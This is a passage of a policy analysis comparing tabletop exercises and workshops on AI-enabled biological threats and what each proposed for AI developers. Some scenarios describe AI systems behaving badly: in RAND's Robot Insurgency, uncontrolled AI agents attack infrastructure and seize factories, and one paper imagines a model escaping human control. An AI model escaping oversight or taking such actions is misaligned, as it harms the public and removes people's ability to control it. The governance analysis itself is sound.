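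Most participants liked the idea of built-in screening and rated its potential effectiveness as medium to high. They were less sure that toolmakers could make it work, and one said that current screening tools "aren't very good". Feldman and colleagues supported these doubts in 2026, arguing that screening a tool's output is fundamentally unsuited to biology because scientists cannot yet reliably predict what a new design will do. NTI had described the same problem three months before the exercise, adding that a shared list of dangerous structures and functions might itself help attackers. Even so, Yassif, who runs NTI's biological programme, wrote in early 2026 that her team was developing a new screening method and a standard way to record how someone had used AI to create a design. DNA companies could consult that record when they received an unfamiliar order.

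Codes of conduct would be easy to introduce, but several participants doubted that they would deter anyone determined to cause harm. That objection is fair for a code aimed at KILL-9 but weaker for one aimed at toolmakers, most of whom do not want to help terrorists and might release their tools differently if their colleagues expected it.

Participants disagreed about punitive measures. Some believed in deterrence, while others doubted that countries would ever agree on enforcement and thought penalties could work only at the national level. Neither argument covers the attackers in this scenario, who wanted most of humanity to die and expected to be safe from the consequences. Sanctions or prison would be more likely to deter a government, or a supplier who hoped to stay in business.

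The organisers limited the option of controlling training data to data that was not yet public or did not yet exist. Most participants would have rejected such controls or explored them only in very limited circumstances. They pointed out that a vast amount of biological data is already public, and they feared that restrictions would hamper medical research. Severance and colleagues report little discussion of unpublished or future data, so the participants mostly rejected a broader measure than the one the organisers had described.

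Experts who advised NTI in 2024 had a better objection. Design tools are meant to perform well on problems that were not in their training data, so leaving out some of the data might not remove a dangerous ability. The developers of OpenFold, an open-source protein tool, found that leaving out whole groups of protein shapes had only a limited effect on its performance. Even so, NTI saw an opportunity to control new data, because AI companies and governments want to produce so much of it. The idea also remained under discussion after participants in Munich expressed a lack of confidence in it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, compares NTI's managed access framework with a *Science* article about governing biological data.

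### What the options left out

None of the six options would have required a developer to obtain a licence, test a model before release or pay for damage that its model helped to cause. The punitive option had the most legal force, but it applied to people, organisations and countries that made AI-enabled biological weapons or misused design tools. A company that carelessly supplied KILL-9 would not clearly have fallen into either group. The option mentioned export controls, which could restrict toolmakers' sales abroad, but only as a penalty for misuse.

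The organisers knew of other options. NTI's 2024 paper included a diagram of safeguards at each stage of a design tool's development, including testing before release and control over access to computing power. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* had already proposed measures for risk assessment, transparency and cybersecurity in 2023. Severance and colleagues do not explain why they chose a shorter list. One possible reason is that there was no agreed way to measure the risks of design tools, so a compulsory test would have been difficult to specify. Licensing would also have been a heavy burden for a university team that gives its software away.

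These reasons are less convincing for large language models, which a few wealthy companies build and already test. In the foreword to the exercise report, NTI's chief executive Ernest Moniz and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger use a chatbot as their example of danger, writing that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had found that its latest model could help someone with a basic technical background develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. They praise the company for working on the problem and warn that others may be less responsible. Their warning is a good argument for rules that apply to every frontier developer, but the participants had no such rule to consider.

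The participants noted that DNA companies could face legal liability if someone used their products to make a weapon. They treated this as a reason for the companies to act voluntarily, and did not propose extending this liability to AI developers. They also wanted countries to discuss "red lines", levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate intervention. A government cannot know that a model has crossed such a line unless somebody tests it, so this proposal would eventually require testing, but the participants did not say who should do the testing or whether the law should require it.

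### Self-governance and the DNA synthesis industry

Participants broadly agreed that academic and corporate developers of biological design tools should lead in writing their own norms and building in safeguards. Their main reason was that developers understand their models' benefits and risks much better than regulators do. They also thought that traditional regulation would be too slow for such a fast-moving technology. For the same reason, they had little interest in new treaties and looked instead to banking and cybersecurity for examples of rules that experts could update quickly.

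Their model was the DNA synthesis industry's voluntary screening. Several participants stressed that the companies acted partly out of self-interest, because screening reduced their legal risks and gave them more influence over future regulation. The precedent shows that competitors can agree on a safety practice that costs them money.

It also shows the limits of such agreements, because some DNA companies never joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not check orders.

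A DNA company also handles every order, so it can refuse the next one if it becomes suspicious, whereas someone who publishes a design tool online has no control over who uses it afterward. A developer who keeps the tool on its own computers is in much the same position as a DNA company, so managed access is the natural way to copy the industry's approach. However, NTI notes that DNA companies' checks on their riskiest orders are stricter than anything in its framework and often include signed approval from a biosafety officer.

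Companies and academic teams may also have different motives. A company with paying customers has a reputation and assets to protect, while an academic team that releases a free tool has less to lose in court and often works in a field that expects open sharing. The participants recognised the problem of open sharing, and some also feared that AI would advance faster than scientists could agree on norms. That fear counts against their own proposal, because one of their main objections to regulation was that it is slow.

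### Who was at the table

Two people at the exercise worked in the DNA industry. Emily LeProust was the chief executive and co-founder of Twist Bioscience, and James Diggans worked on biosecurity there. They could explain from experience how voluntary screening worked, but they also had an interest in presenting it as a success.

The other twelve included Graham Allison, an international relations scholar at Harvard; Jane Halton, the chair of CEPI; and Juan Zarate, a counterterrorism specialist. Beth Cameron, who had led NTI's first Munich exercises, returned as a participant. Colonel Roman Woelfel, who ran the German armed forces' microbiology institute, seems to have been the only one in government service. Those with AI expertise included Brian Tse, the founder of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI; Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University; and Bryan Rich, who led AI work for health and defence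 clients at the consulting firm Accenture.

Nobody on the participant list represented a frontier developer or came from an organisation known mainly for building biological design tools. The participants therefore gave the leading role to people who were not there to say whether they wanted it or could afford it. NTI did have contacts at frontier developers. It says Anthropic and Google DeepMind both sent representatives to a meeting it held on AI and biology ten months earlier.

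### The authors' four recommendations

Severance and colleagues based their recommendations on the discussion, but went beyond it in places.

| Recommendation | Closest view among participants |
|---|---|
| Governments, industry and philanthropies should fund research into safeguards for AI tools in biology | Managed access was promising, and screening needed more development |
| Governments should set up institutes for AI safety and security | None recorded |
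| Countries should share best practices through a global platform | The world needed an official forum, but not a new formal regime |
| Scientists and security agencies should use AI for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | Safeguards should not sacrifice AI's benefits |

The research agenda in the first recommendation covers managed access, screening, incentives and "accountability frameworks". The last term is undefined but could include developer liability. The agenda does not mention controls on training data, which fits the participants' low opinion of such controls.

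The second recommendation could affect developers the most. Ten countries and the European Union had made commitments on AI safety institutes at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the authors wanted more governments to do the same. The institutes would test the safeguards that companies proposed and help governments decide on guidelines, incentives and regulations. The authors also suggested that independent testing could reduce the need for restrictive regulation by assuring governments that voluntary standards were good enough. An institute could therefore lead to binding rules or help companies avoid them, depending on whether its government was willing to act when a company's safeguards failed the test.

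None of the four recommendations would create a legal duty for AI developers. Most of the pressure on them would be financial, through proposed tax credits for safety research and preferential treatment in government purchasing. A frontier developer that sells to governments might care about the purchasing preference, while a university team would be more likely to respond to a condition on its grants.

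### The AIxBio Global Forum

The platform in the third recommendation partly existed already. The authors gave the example of the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI had set up. ("AIxBio" is NTI's shorthand for AI combined with the life sciences.) They were in effect asking governments to support NTI's own project, although the participants had independently seen a need for something similar. However, the participants wanted an "official" forum, and a non-profit cannot make its forum official without governments.

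NTI began planning the forum at a meeting in January 2024. More than 25 people attended the first full meeting that April, including experts from China, India and Nigeria. Attendees wanted to involve countries without advanced AI because, as one of them put it, the benefits of AI would require investment but "the risks will come for free". That autumn, according to Teran's *Risky Business*, two working groups brought together more than 50 experts, including some from major AI companies. One group worked on safeguards for biological design tools, and the other on forecasting and assessing risks.

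AI companies were represented in the forum, unlike at the Munich exercise. NTI's web page *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members including Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Diggans and Tse from the exercise, Andrew Hebbeler of CEPI, and Piers Millett, who runs the DNA screening organisation IBBIS.

NTI's 2025 *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, the forum's main public document so far, warns of a possible global catastrophe within a few years if safeguards do not improve. Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, who signed as an individual. They called on governments, industry and others to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches", wording broad enough for people with very different views on regulation to sign.

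NTI's own announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, was more specific. It recommended that governments spread best practices through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives once those practices existed. This differs from the Munich participants' preference for self-governance because it treats voluntary norms as a starting point for government rules. DNA screening similarly began as an industry practice and later became a subject for legislation.

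The Munich options did not include testing AI systems for dangerous biological abilities, but the forum has since taken up this work. NTI and Concordia AI launched a working group for testers in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Developers already use such tests to decide whether to strengthen safeguards or restrict access, but NTI points out that two testers can get different results because they set up the system differently rather than because one model is more dangerous. The group plans to agree on shared terms and on the minimum that testers should report.

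These reporting conventions will be voluntary. In an August 2026 overview of the project, NTI (2026) warns that none of the tests measures biological risk directly. A test might measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, or how much it improves a person's performance. To make testing compulsory, a government would have to choose which of these to measure and what result should stop a release.

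## RAND's Viral Uplift exercises for the US government

In ten separate exercises, RAND asked a total of 119 people to respond as leaders of the US government to a scenario called Viral Uplift. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues published the results in April 2026. NTI's exercise in Munich was smaller, with fourteen participants who discussed a related crisis, an AI-enabled attack, once as members of an imaginary commission of inquiry.

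The players therefore had to respond to one outbreak while trying to prevent the next, two problems that NTI had mostly kept separate. Unlike KILL-9's deliberate release, the release in Viral Uplift was an accident, so a threat of retaliation could not have prevented it directly.

### The Infinite Potential format

Viral Uplift is one of the scenarios on Infinite Potential, RAND's platform for short exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. RAND calls these "Day After AGI" exercises, after an older RAND method called "The Day After...". That method was used in studies of nuclear proliferation before RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* applied it to attacks on information systems.

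*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis for the United States and a "signpost" on the way to a future transformed by AI. Acting as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the players work out what the crisis means for national security and discuss their options. They then recommend a way forward to the president, who, as in Clade X, is not in the room.

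The Viral Uplift exercises had about twelve players each. In a two-hour session, that leaves an average of about ten minutes per person, and less once briefings are included. Ten minutes is enough to state and defend a priority, but probably not to work out what a law on AI models should require.

Shenk and colleagues describe the participants as senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. This suggests that more of them worked in government than at Munich in 2025, where only one participant seems to have done so. The US government may not have been the client, though. RAND started at least one later study in the series on its own initiative and paid for it with its own income and gifts from supporters, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*.

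### What ten exercises can show that one cannot

A single exercise cannot show whether the scenario or the people in the room produced the result. One persuasive virologist or retired general can win over everyone else, and the after-action report will then present that person's opinion as the group's. If ten groups hear the same facts and keep arguing about the same issues, the problem is a more likely cause than the participants.

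Repetition also makes disagreement easier to find. If a quarter of all such groups would reject some measure, a single exercise would have a 75% chance of missing this, but ten independent exercises would have only about a 6% chance of all missing it (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). Girven expects repeated runs to reveal where experts agree and where their intuitions differ.

RAND has since taken the idea further. Its web page *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports "hundreds" of simulations, and its *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines 26 of them, with standardised note-taking to make the records easier to compare.

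People in a group influence one another, so 119 participants in ten groups provide much less evidence than 119 separate interviews would. Repeating the exercise also cannot correct an error that every run shares. For instance, if RAND's briefing overstated what AI can do, all ten groups would have started from the same mistake.

The main finding of Viral Uplift does benefit from repetition. Shenk and colleagues report that participants' views of the threat, and the policies they recommended, "consistently hinged" on their judgements about four issues:

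- how much AI changes the biological threat, as a "force multiplier" or as a "game changer"
- whether limits on AI models achieve more than going after particular threat actors
- at what point a government should escalate, and what would deter its rivals
- how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for the sake of security

This finding shows what people's advice depends on, which is more useful to a policymaker than a vote would be, because a policymaker who knows why two officials disagree can look for evidence that would settle the matter. RAND's public summary does not include the number of participants who took each side.

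### A force multiplier or a game changer

In ordinary military usage, a force multiplier makes people more effective at something they could already attempt. A game changer would let people carry out attacks they previously couldn't, or overcome existing defences. Officials have reason to expand existing defences if they see AI as a force multiplier, and more reason to look for new ones if they see it as a game changer.

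The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior US policymakers, takes the second view. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, which followed a public meeting in June 2026, the commission writes that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape". The evidence that Chan and colleagues reviewed suggests that AI is closer to a force multiplier, and barely even that for novices in a laboratory. This could change quickly. A presenter on RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment earlier that year in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, although these infect bacteria rather than people.

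Viral Uplift probably pushed its players towards the more alarming answer, because in the scenario an AI-generated virus had caused a pandemic before they had to decide anything. They could still have called AI a force multiplier if they thought skilled people had done most of the work.

Whether AI has transformed the threat also matters less for policy than one might expect. The commission believes it has, yet it wants the United States to invest in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, forensics and DNA synthesis screening as well as in evaluating and safeguarding AI models. Most of these are older biosecurity measures, some of them improved with AI.

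### Restricting models or pursuing attackers

This is the judgement that matters most for AI companies. RAND's summary includes the disagreement but not the players' arguments, so the arguments below come from a separate biosecurity strategy that RAND (2026) published in August, the Munich discussion, and the scenario itself.

The best argument for restricting models is that a government can only pursue attackers it knows about. KILL-9 passed as a biotechnology start-up, and a person working alone might attract even less attention. A safeguard on a model applies even to users nobody suspects, including careless ones who never intended to release anything. RAND's strategy partly supports this argument, concluding that cutting off access to key materials and information may be enough to disrupt a lone individual with few resources or little expertise. Restricting the leading language models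 would also be fairly easy because few companies build them.

Restrictions, however, work worst against the most capable attackers. A government that wants a biological weapon can train its own model or download a free one, which is roughly why the Munich participants saw little chance of keeping AI tools from states. RAND's strategy also treats state programmes and well-funded groups as harder to stop, and says that higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught may be more likely to discourage them. Restrictions also affect every legitimate researcher, unlike investigations, which mainly affect suspects. If only the United States restricted its models, an attacker could look for a foreign one. RAND warns that several of its proposed safeguards lose their effectiveness if the country acts alone.

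Viral Uplift had both states and non-state actors racing to acquire weapons, so each side could cite part of the scenario as support. I don't expect more discussion to settle the disagreement, because the arguments are mostly about different attackers.

A government would need both restrictions and investigation, because restrictions alone would leave it exposed to attacks by states, and investigation alone could miss attackers it had never heard of.

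RAND's strategy therefore combines the two approaches in nine safeguards. The last column of the table is a judgement about who would have to implement them.

| Purpose | Number | What they include | Would AI developers have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-source models, managed access | Yes |
| Screen purchases | 1 | Checks on biological materials and the customers who order them | No, suppliers would |
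| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution, rapid outbreak response | Mostly no, governments would |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI model use, sharing of warning signs | Yes, together with governments |

The last row complicates the choice that RAND's players faced. Monitoring how people use a model is a way to find threat actors, but only the company that runs the model, or someone with access to its records, can do it. An official who preferred to pursue attackers might therefore still want to require AI companies to watch for suspicious users and report them. This requirement would not help with a model that people run on their own computers, because the developer can't see how they use it.

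These nine safeguards are the work of RAND's researchers, and they are not evidence of what the Viral Uplift players wanted.

### Deterrence and the cost to science

An escalation threshold is the point at which a government would move to a stronger response, such as sanctions or military force. In a race for biological weapons, that point could come when a rival starts a programme, has a working weapon or uses one. Waiting risks another pandemic, but acting early risks a conflict over research that turns out to be defensive. In NTI's 2020 scenario, the government of Aplea claimed that its research was defensive.

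An accidental release makes the decision harder, because other governments may mistake it for an attack. The doubt in Dark Winter was about who had attacked, but in Viral Uplift a government could identify the source correctly and still be wrong about whether the release was deliberate.

RAND's strategy lists early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response as ways to deter attacks. Attribution makes punishment more likely, while early warning and rapid response reduce the damage an attacker can hope to cause. This reasoning applies best to governments, which have something to lose, and much less to a group like KILL-9.

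The remaining judgement concerns the downsides of security measures. NTI's organisers asked how much useful science each option would hold back, and RAND's players also considered commercial progress. Commercial progress is a natural concern for people playing the US government, since many of the leading AI companies are American. The US government has more power over those companies than other governments do, and would lose more economically if it restricted them badly.

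The scientific benefits could also be substantial. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's strategy, said on the podcast that she hoped AI would speed up the search for treatments for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. She also takes the dangers seriously, having previously built up the federal government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. How much a restriction would slow research depends on its design, and the effect could range from the minor nuisance of a one-time identity check to the end of a project that relied on a withdrawn model.

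### The capabilities and playbooks

Participants ranked biological surveillance and early warning first among the proposed capabilities. RAND's summary also lists monitoring and analysis of proliferation, and more intelligence and counterintelligence, but does not give their ranks.

Surveillance may have come first because it is useful however one judges the four issues. It helps whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer, whether an outbreak is an accident or an attack, and even if nobody has identified the threat actor. It also does not require any scientist or company to give up a model, so people who disagreed about almost everything else could have agreed on it. The summary does not give the participants' reasons, but if this explanation is right, surveillance was the easiest measure to accept and not necessarily the most effective.

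Its main weakness is that it detects an outbreak only after the pathogen is in people, animals or the environment. In NTI's 2025 scenario, the virus had reached twelve other countries by the first move. Earlier detection would have gained time, but the value of that time depends on having a vaccine, a drug or some other way to slow the spread.

Proliferation monitoring would start sooner, with a search for people trying to acquire a weapon. It could mean watching laboratories and purchases, which governments and suppliers could do without help from AI companies, or watching how people use AI models, which would require the companies' help. RAND's summary does not specify which the participants had in mind.

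It also lists no specific measures for AI companies. The exercises therefore show that restricting models was a serious enough option to divide opinion, but not which restrictions anyone proposed, whether those should be voluntary or binding, or how many participants supported them.

The summary has a similar gap on playbooks, which are plans agreed in advance for who does what in a particular kind of crisis. Shenk and colleagues say the playbooks suggest ways to use the proposed capabilities to deal with the four issues, but the summary does not describe any individual playbook. RAND's later report on economic scenarios gives an idea of what one might contain. It recommends playbooks for managing the government's relations with dominant AI firms, on matters ranging from "information-sharing to emergency intervention". Such a plan would help in a crisis like Viral Uplift, when officials might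 urgently need a company's records or want it to withdraw a model, but it would not give them the legal authority they would need to compel the company.

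## Exercises and workshops that start from the AI model

The players in Viral Uplift put disease surveillance first, a natural response to a spreading virus. They might have asked more of AI companies if the crisis had looked like a failure of AI. Several exercises and expert meetings have started from the AI model instead of an outbreak, which allows a rough test of this idea. Some participants did turn to developers more readily. But in the closest comparison, between two RAND scenarios with the same format, the AI failure prompted less debate about restricting models than the outbreak had.

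### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, in the same two-hour format as Viral Uplift. The story opens after a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that the attackers are AI agents (programs that plan and act on their own) that no human controls, and that they have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

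Smith and colleagues report that 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official among its twelve members, while all eleven members of the fourth were officials. Smith and colleagues do not mention any participants from AI companies.

All four groups wanted to shut down dangerous machines without shutting down everything, and they thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. Officials would have to know which machines were in use and work with the companies that built, sold and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested physical off switches, because attackers might already control the software. In two runs, players considered what could have been done before the crisis, and they worried about how so many switches would affect security and civil rights. A compulsory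 switch would place a duty on the makers of robots and vehicles, but not on the developer of the AI model.

The players mostly saw AI companies as a source of help. They wanted to capture and study copies of the agents, find out who had made or owned them, and learn whether the attack was an accident. Because private companies have so much of the expertise, some players suggested a partnership with AI labs that the government could activate quickly, while others preferred a team inside the government. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research during a cyberattack so the country could build AI defences.

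Smith and colleagues report no proposal to license AI developers or require them to test models before release. This is partly because the agents were already loose, so a rule about releasing models would not have stopped them. The players also did not know who had made the agents, so they had no developer to hold responsible. Much of their advice instead depended on whether China or rogue agents had launched the attack. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war, but would need China's help to lock down networks if rogue agents were responsible.

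RAND runs the exercises because Smith and colleagues expect US policy on advanced AI to develop through crises, and think it unlikely that the government will rely mainly on rules made in advance. RAND therefore uses the exercises to ask about capabilities for an emergency.

The players could have proposed such duties, because the first turn asked them how to prevent future attacks. None did, which is some evidence that licensing was not on their minds, but there were only four runs. If a quarter of all such groups would call for licensing, there would be about a one in three chance that none of these four did (0.75^4 ≈ 0.32).

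The players' advice in Viral Uplift depended on four judgements, one of which was whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers. None of the seven key issues that Smith and colleagues identified in Robot Insurgency concerned limits on models. This is probably because limits on AI models might still have stopped someone from making the next virus in Viral Uplift, whereas the dangerous AI in Robot Insurgency had already escaped.

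### A state-backed model in three European capitals

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a cabinet that had to deal with an AI company. Criminals were using the company's fictional model, FlowGPT, which the players' own government had funded and promoted, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, meaning that anybody could download and run it.

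These officials spent much more time on the developer than the Robot Insurgency players had. They could not judge how dangerous FlowGPT was without relying on the company's own assessment, which might be biased. They wanted the government to have its own experts to evaluate AI risks and to receive regular information from developers. They also wanted to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because they had lost time arguing about what they were facing. Some proposals for protecting vital infrastructure included restricting access to the model.

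The government's support for FlowGPT made it harder for officials to act, because they would have had to admit that they had backed a dangerous product and accept the economic cost of turning against a company they considered a strategic asset. But the funding also gave them influence. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and purchasing to obtain more information from developers. Attaching conditions to this money would work like the biosecurity conditions on research grants that participants discussed in Munich.

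The open-weight model took away most of that influence. A government can press a company to block users or withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers. In June 2026, for instance, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company cut off all customers to be sure of complying, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Nobody can block or withdraw copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. The officials recognised that open-weight models are harder to monitor and safeguard, but the priorities in Shamir and colleagues' summary don't include a rule on who may release one.

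The organisers may have influenced the results. RAND ran the exercises with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, and the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI models. They helped write the scenario, so it is not surprising that the exercises showed a need for independent evaluation. Even so, the players were serving officials who might have to make such decisions in a real crisis, and the same issues dominated in all three countries.

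### Exercises with AI companies among the roles or guests

Whether participants discuss AI developers may depend on the scenario and on whether anyone in the exercise represents those developers. Students at Georgia Tech designed a half-day simulation in which faculty members played governments, companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The crises included cyberattacks and a possible biological attack.

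When a fictional WHO report described AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia, the professor playing China closed the country's borders and brought back lockdowns, which confused other countries and damaged the economy in the story. The simulation's director told Georgia Tech that there was "no way I could have predicted that response". The most dramatic decision was a traditional response to an epidemic, even though two AI developers were among the roles. One person made it in a single run of a pilot, so it is weak evidence of what China or anyone else would do. The players later discussed how the profit motive might distort access to information and speed up an AI arms race, but the university's account includes no proposed rule for AI companies.

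Real AI companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, attended a four-hour exercise that the US government's cybersecurity agency held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024. More than fifty AI experts from government and industry took part. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the agency did not disclose what the fictional incident was, but that part of the aim was to work out how government and companies could share information about threats. Companies can share that information voluntarily, and an agency that depends on their cooperation presumably has little reason to discuss penalties.

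### Asking directly about the law

The most detailed proposals for binding duties came from a meeting that had no fictional crisis. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had run Clade X and Event 201, held the meeting in Washington on 29 November 2023 and invited 51 people. Nine came from six AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Officials from the White House and five US departments attended, and British officials joined remotely.

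The organisers asked how to hold AI developers accountable and what legal requirements they should face beyond those in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The agenda included fines, compulsory pauses in development, and liability for harm from models that had complied with every rule. It mostly covered large language models and similar general-purpose systems, and only briefly addressed biological design tools.

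The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* proposes that the US government should:

- forbid the release of a highly capable model until testers have checked it for pandemic risks and the developer has dealt with any they find
- require independent evaluations and audits, with spot checks by the government
- make developers report incidents, without assigning blame
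- set a standard of care in law and make companies liable if they fall below it

Companies that met the standard would get some legal protection, and a single federal law could override conflicting state laws. The Center also wanted Congress to consider strict liability for catastrophes, which would make a company pay even if it had taken every required precaution. This would give developers a reason to look for dangers that the rules had missed. But no company could pay for a pandemic like the one in NTI's 2025 scenario, and once the damage is large enough to bankrupt a company, further damage does not increase the penalty it faces. Testing before release avoids this problem because it happens before anyone is hurt.

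These proposals are the Center's own, and it does not claim that the participants agreed with them. The discussion was not for attribution, so there is no public record of what the AI companies said about them. The Center admitted that the risk was still "nascent" and that important questions about the evidence were unresolved, but it wanted compulsory safety measures anyway. It had been far vaguer in 2018, when it called only for an "international strategy" in Clade X's goal on dangerous research.

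### Workshops in Paris and Washington

NTI and RAND brought about 25 experts together in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. NTI says the group included policymakers, biosecurity experts, and people from government AI safety institutes and organisations that develop AI models. Jaime Yassif of NTI chaired the meeting with Sella Nevo of RAND, who had also attended the Johns Hopkins meeting.

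The participants strongly supported "if-then" thresholds, under which a test showing that a model has a specified dangerous ability triggers a response agreed in advance, such as tighter access. Participants in NTI's 2021 exercise wanted similar triggers for outbreaks, based on case numbers rather than model tests. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) also lists calls for testing both general and specialised AI tools, and discussion of access controls, secure computing and audits.

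All of these would require developers to act, but the published takeaways do not include a recommendation to compel them by law. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* lists eight proposed actions, including international standards and flexible "coalitions of the willing". An if-then threshold is only as effective as the action it triggers. A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it, unless a regulator or a contract prevents this.

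NTI held its Munich exercise the same month, and the two had much in common. Participants in Munich also wanted countries to discuss red lines for AI capabilities, and they preferred managed access to the other options. Participants in Paris said more about how to measure a model's abilities, probably because AI safety institutes and model developers took part. Including a fictional pandemic does not seem to have made much difference.

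The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, held a larger roundtable in June 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. More than fifty people attended from universities, industry and government, including staff from two congressional offices. Many thought safeguards and access controls on models were necessary but not enough. They saw the most practical opportunities outside the model, particularly in synthesis screening and other checks on supplies.

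Participants also complained that the evidence was out of date. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. This delay is a problem for any rule that depends on test results, including if-then thresholds, because a dangerous model could be in use for years before a reliable study of it is published.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) presents five policy options, which it says the participants did not necessarily endorse. The only one addressed to AI companies is worded as voluntary: developers "could adopt" managed access and monitoring for abilities relevant to biology. A background paper for the event had also mentioned a licensing system for especially risky AI tools in biology, to be introduced only if such abilities clearly emerged, but the final list does not include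 this stronger measure.

RAND returned to the subject in January 2026 at a workshop with the organisation Helena. Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, say that 22 participants worked in small teams on different parts of the problem, including AI model capabilities, supply chain weaknesses and governance gaps. The organisers included both digital and physical measures in the assignment, so the results were unlikely to favour only one type.

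### Three emergencies on paper

The strongest interventions against AI developers come from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). Wasil, Smith and two colleagues wrote their own scenarios for three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and a company publishes a model that people then use to develop biological weapons. For each, they ask how the US government would detect the danger, what it could do, and what it lacks.

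In the biological scenario, the company's scientists disagree about whether its safeguards will hold. The executives side with the optimists and release the model for anyone to download. Within months, users find a cheap way around the safeguards. Wasil and colleagues argue that the government must act before release, because it cannot recall the model afterwards. For the most dangerous models, it could ban open release or require the developer to make a "safety case", a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low.

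The other scenarios lead to more drastic measures. If a model seems about to escape control, the authors want the government to halt its development and secure it against theft within 48 hours. They speculate that the United States would then take over the most dangerous AI research and run it as a national project. To prevent theft, the government could require companies to keep powerful models in highly secure facilities.

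Wasil and colleagues also recommend placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors who work permanently at nuclear plants. They argue that a company's employees are often the first to notice a dangerous ability in a model. Under the rules in force when they wrote, a developer had to report the results of safety tests but did not have to run any, and a worrying discovery made outside a formal test could go unreported.

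This paper is useful for comparing threats because the same authors used the same method for all three. The biological scenario still led them to propose rules for developers, since it began with the decision to release a model rather than with patients in hospital. But nobody else had to accept the proposals, whereas in a live exercise the authors might have had to persuade an official worried about the economy or a company that would lose money.

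### Explanations other than the AI framing

The next table includes two exercises that began with an outbreak. Its right-hand column gives the most demanding measure for AI developers in each published account.

| Event or paper | Starting point | Main question | Most demanding developer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | Outbreak | How should the US government respond? | Limits on models, which divided the players |
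| NTI's 2025 Munich exercise | Outbreak | How can we stop misuse of biological AI tools? | Managed access, voluntary |
| Robot Insurgency | Cyberattack by AI agents | How should the US government respond? | Partnership with AI labs, voluntary |
| European exercises | Criminals misuse a state-backed model | How should the cabinet respond? | Giving the government information, possibly as a condition of public money |
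| Johns Hopkins meeting | No crisis | What should the law require of developers? | Tests before release and liability, binding |
| Paris workshop | No crisis | Which thresholds and safeguards do we need? | If-then thresholds and audits, with no legal duty specified |
| Washington roundtable | No crisis | Where can we reduce the risk? | Managed access and monitoring, voluntary |
| Wasil and colleagues | Failures in the control, security or release of a model | How can the US government detect, prevent and respond to the threat? | Halting development or nationalising it, binding |

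An AI crisis alone did not reliably lead participants to propose duties for developers. The question they were asked seems to matter more. Participants who had to manage an emergency asked for information, plans and technical help, whether the emergency was a virus or a cyberattack. The Johns Hopkins meeting produced a list of legal requirements after its organisers asked for one. Participants also appear more likely to propose duties for developers when the scenario includes a developer whom officials can identify and influence, as it did in the first turn of the European exercises.

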